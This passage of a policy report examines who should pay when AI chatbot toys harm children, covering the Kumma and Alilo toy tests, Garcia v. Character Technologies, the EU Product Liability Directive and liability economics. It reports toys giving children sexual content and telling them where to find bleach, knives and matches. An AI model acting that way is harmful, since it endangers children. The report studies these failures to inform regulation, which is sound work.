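| November 2025 | Withdrew its AI toys, then resumed sales | FoloToy, the seller | Its own decision |
| March 2026 | Asked whether the suspension still applied | PIRG | Publicity |
| November 2026 | Published a second test of Kumma | PIRG | Publicity |

News reports on Kumma mention no order from a regulator. In September 2025, before PIRG published its tests, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, told OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots might affect children. In March 2026 senators urged the FTC to act on AI toys. Their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), cited PIRG's evidence that some toys broke the federal law on children's privacy.

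Governments and shops have since acted on AI toys more generally. California banned making and selling "any toy that includes a companion chatbot" until 2031, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 867*. The ban became law on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). It applies to toymakers and shops but not to a developer that only supplies the model.

The UK government began investigating a plush bunny for toddlers that had given sexualised answers. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reports that it was one of at least 28 AI toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of such toys. Ten days later, Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*, reported that Amazon was removing many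 of them and would check new ones much more strictly. Unlike a developer, a shop can remove a toy whatever model it runs on.

### How well developers enforce their policies

In March 2026, PIRG researchers also signed up with five AI developers to test how easily a toymaker could get access to a model. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the planned product and mostly asked for an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. The researchers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated a talking teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

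They also found more than 20 toys marketed as using OpenAI's models and five marketed as using Google's, despite Google's ban on products for under-18s. NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News report, says that some sellers misspelled the models' names or claimed to use both companies' models, so the claims may be false. It also says that Anthropic's additional rules on products for minors never appeared to customers who signed up as individuals instead of organisations.

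The sign-up test measures only the first stage of enforcement. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs automated checks on API traffic and acts against customers that break its rules. A developer could reasonably let almost anyone sign up and rely on catching misuse later, as payment companies do with fraud. But a check for obviously abusive requests may not detect that the user is four years old, because the toymaker doesn't have to pass on the child's age.

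Another toy's case suggests that later checks are unreliable too. In December 2025 PIRG reported that a toy bunny made by Alilo gave sexual answers. OpenAI was still investigating whether Alilo was using its API, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. When PIRG tested the bunny again in 2026, it still gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find bleach and knives.

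Nobody outside the developers has measured the most useful figure, the share of apps that break a developer's rules and lose access as a result. Measuring it would require a list of all the apps that use a model. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews products for families, found that 27% of the answers it got from AI toys were inappropriate for children. That figure measures the toys and doesn't show how well developers enforce their rules, because an unsuitable answer could mean that a developer failed to enforce its policy or that the policy allowed the toy.

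### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The Kumma tests didn't involve an injured child, so no court had to decide whether the toymaker or OpenAI should pay. An American court came close to deciding a similar question in a case about the chatbot service Character.AI.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character Technologies' service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on conversational models at Google before starting the company, and Google supplied it with cloud computing. In 2024 Google also paid to license the company's technology and hired the founders back.

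The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, and on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of it. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

Character Technologies argued that the chatbots' words were speech protected by the US Constitution. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were speech. She also ruled that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. American product liability law had traditionally dealt with physical goods, and courts had often treated software as a service. The distinction between product and service matters because a person injured by a defective product can often win without proving that the manufacturer was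 careless.

In her claim against Google, Garcia treated the company's technology as a component of the app. Under the usual American rule, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component was defective, or if the company substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had taken part in integrating its models into Character.AI, and Conway let that claim continue. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies cause the harm.

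A developer that only sells API access is in a stronger position than Google was. OpenAI probably never discussed Kumma's design with FoloToy, so an injured family would have to show that GPT-4o itself was defective. OpenAI's admission about long conversations would help the family, but OpenAI could reply that the model was reasonably safe for adults and that its rules required customers to protect children.

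In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, but did not disclose the terms. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether Google was responsible. Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts, although lawyers can cite it. By October 2026 the company behind Character.AI was in bankruptcy, so anyone with an unpaid claim against it would have to compete with its other creditors. A claim against a supplier like Google may then be the only one worth much.

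### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law will soon settle some of the questions that Garcia left open. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless.

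The directive defines software as a product however it is supplied, so an app that runs on a remote server counts. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it in the course of a business. A manufacturer that puts exempt software into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

Suppose a toy like Kumma tells a German child how to light a match, and the child is badly burned. The family could have a claim against several companies:

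- **The toymaker** is the manufacturer of the toy. If it is based outside the EU, the importer and any authorised representative in the EU are liable too. If there is neither, the company that stores and ships the toy can be liable.
- **The model's developer** is liable if its model counts as a component, was itself defective and made the toy defective, provided that the toymaker agreed to its use.
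- **A fine-tuner** counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the model outside the original developer's control and then supplied the new version.
- **An online marketplace** can be liable if it made the toy look like its own product or one sold under its control, and does not promptly identify a responsible company in the EU.

The directive's rule for modifiers doesn't depend on compute, unlike the AI Act's one-third threshold. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, a change is substantial under the directive if it altered the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen, and created or increased a danger. A company that removed a model's refusals using little compute could therefore be liable as a manufacturer even though it had no duties as a model provider under the AI Act. A modifier can avoid liability by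 showing that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed.

The hardest question for developers is when a general-purpose model is defective. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A developer could argue that a model works properly if it explains to adults how to use matches. That argument weakens once the developer knows that many toymakers use the model, because it can then easily foresee that children will use it too.

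The directive also helps people who lack information about how a product works. If a family presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, the family may need to show only that the defect or effect is likely.

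If more than one company is liable for the same harm, the family can recover the full amount from any of them. A developer can't use its terms of service to escape liability to the child, though it can ask the toymaker for reimbursement. But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. A child who was merely upset by what a bear said would have no claim. The directive doesn't require companies to carry insurance.

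### Choosing who should pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a talking bear, that is usually the toymaker. It can limit the length of conversations, filter replies and choose a model suited to children, and it is the only company in the chain that knows the user is holding a toy. But the developer can improve the model's behaviour in long conversations more cheaply than the toymaker can, because one improvement helps every customer.

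A company may fail to use even the cheapest way to prevent an accident if it doesn't know about the danger. The toymaker sees complaints and full conversations, but the developer knows more about how its model fails and can compare thousands of customers. OpenAI knew about the problem with long conversations before PIRG tested Kumma. If a developer keeps such knowledge to itself, there is a good case for making it share the cost.

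A third test is whether the company can pay for the harm. Small app companies often cannot, even when they are best placed to prevent it. A company is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court might order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained why such companies have less incentive to be careful.

Suppose a wrapper company could spend $50,000 on a precaution that would remove a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is

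1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

The precaution is worth twice what it costs, so the company should take it. But if the company has only $500,000 in assets, it can't lose more than that. The most it expects to pay without the precaution is

1% × $500,000 = $5,000

The precaution would cost the company $50,000 and save it $5,000. A company that cared only about money would skip it, even if the law made the company fully liable and the courts never made a mistake. The threat of a lawsuit would justify the expense only if the company had at least $5 million in assets.

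The same calculation gives companies a reason to sell products that do more harm than good. Suppose the toy earned a profit of $60,000 and nobody could make it safer. Its expected harm of $100,000 would exceed the profit, but the company would still expect to come out $55,000 ahead. A large company could get the same advantage by putting a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets.

These figures leave out reasons to take care other than lawsuits. The owners may not want to hurt children, and bad publicity can reduce a company's sales, as FoloToy found just before Christmas. Regulators can also require precautions before any harm occurs. Shavell argues that liability alone gives a small company too little reason to prevent a large harm.

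### Insurance, joint liability and supplier liability

The table shows who would pay if the $10 million harm happened and the wrapper company had $500,000. The second row assumes a court finds the developer 10% responsible and the wrapper company 90%. In the other rows that involve the developer, the developer first recovers what it can from the wrapper company.

| Rule | Wrapper company pays | Developer pays | Insurer pays | Family receives |
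|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrapper company is liable | $0.5 million | Nothing | Nothing | $0.5 million |
| Each company pays only its own share | $0.5 million | $1 million | Nothing | $1.5 million |
| Joint liability | $0.5 million | $9.5 million | Nothing | $10 million |
| Supplier liability | $0.5 million | $9.5 million | Nothing | $10 million |
| Compulsory insurance for the full harm | Its premium | Nothing | $10 million | $10 million |

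Joint and supplier liability give the same figures here, but they apply in different cases. Under joint liability, the family must first show that the developer is legally responsible for part of the harm, for example because its model was defective. Supplier liability would make the developer liable for harm from its customer's product even if the model was not defective.

Insurance can restore the missing incentive. An insurer that covered the full $10 million would need to charge at least $100,000 without the precaution, but could charge very little with it. The wrapper company would then spend $50,000 to save nearly $100,000. This works only if the insurer can check that the company took the precaution, because a company that pays the same premium either way has no financial reason to be careful.

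A small company also has little reason to buy such a policy unless the law requires it, since it would pay $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000. Insurers may not want to sell one either, because they have few past claims from which to estimate the risk of an AI toy, and a new version of the model can make those estimates out of date. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

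**Joint liability** ensures that a family gets paid if any responsible company has enough money. It also gives the developer a reason to find out what its customers are doing, because it may have to cover their shares. A developer with 10% of the responsibility might pay 95% of the damages, which can seem unfair, but without joint liability the child would bear most of the loss. Unlike the child, who can't choose the toy's supplier, the developer can choose its customers.

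**Supplier liability** gives the developer the strongest reason to act. It would expect to lose $95,000 on the wrapper company, so it would gain by insisting on the $50,000 precaution, or even by paying for it. It might gain more by building a safeguard that many customers could use. If a child-safety filter cost $1 million to develop and 1,000 customers could use it, it would cost $1,000 per customer. PIRG's sign-up test suggests that most developers currently feel little pressure to take such steps.

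The main objection is that developers might refuse small customers. If the wrapper company pays $2,000 a year for API access, no developer would accept an expected loss of $95,000 to keep it as a customer, and investigating the company might also cost more than $2,000. A careful two-person company might lose the access that large toymakers with lawyers and insurance would keep. Banks that answer for their partners' conduct face a similar choice between supervising a small partner and dropping it.

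How serious this is depends on the product. Losing a few talking bears seems acceptable if it keeps dangerous ones away from toddlers, but the same rule could deprive a small clinic of a useful translation tool. Legislators could limit supplier liability to products for children, or cap it. They could also protect developers that had checked the customer's product and supplied suitable filters, though developers might then do only the minimum needed to qualify.

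Supplier liability could also make some customers less careful. Rohan Pitchford, in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (1995), studied banks that must pay for pollution by the firms they finance. Such a bank charges higher interest to cover its risk. The firm then earns less when nothing goes wrong, but still loses everything after a serious accident, so it has less to gain from avoiding one. Developers could cause the same problem by raising every customer's price instead of checking what each one does.

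A toymaker that lost its access could also turn to an open-weight model. Its developer might be in another country, might have released the model non-commercially, or might have no contract with the toymaker. The family would then have a claim only against the toymaker, so compulsory insurance would protect it better than supplier liability.
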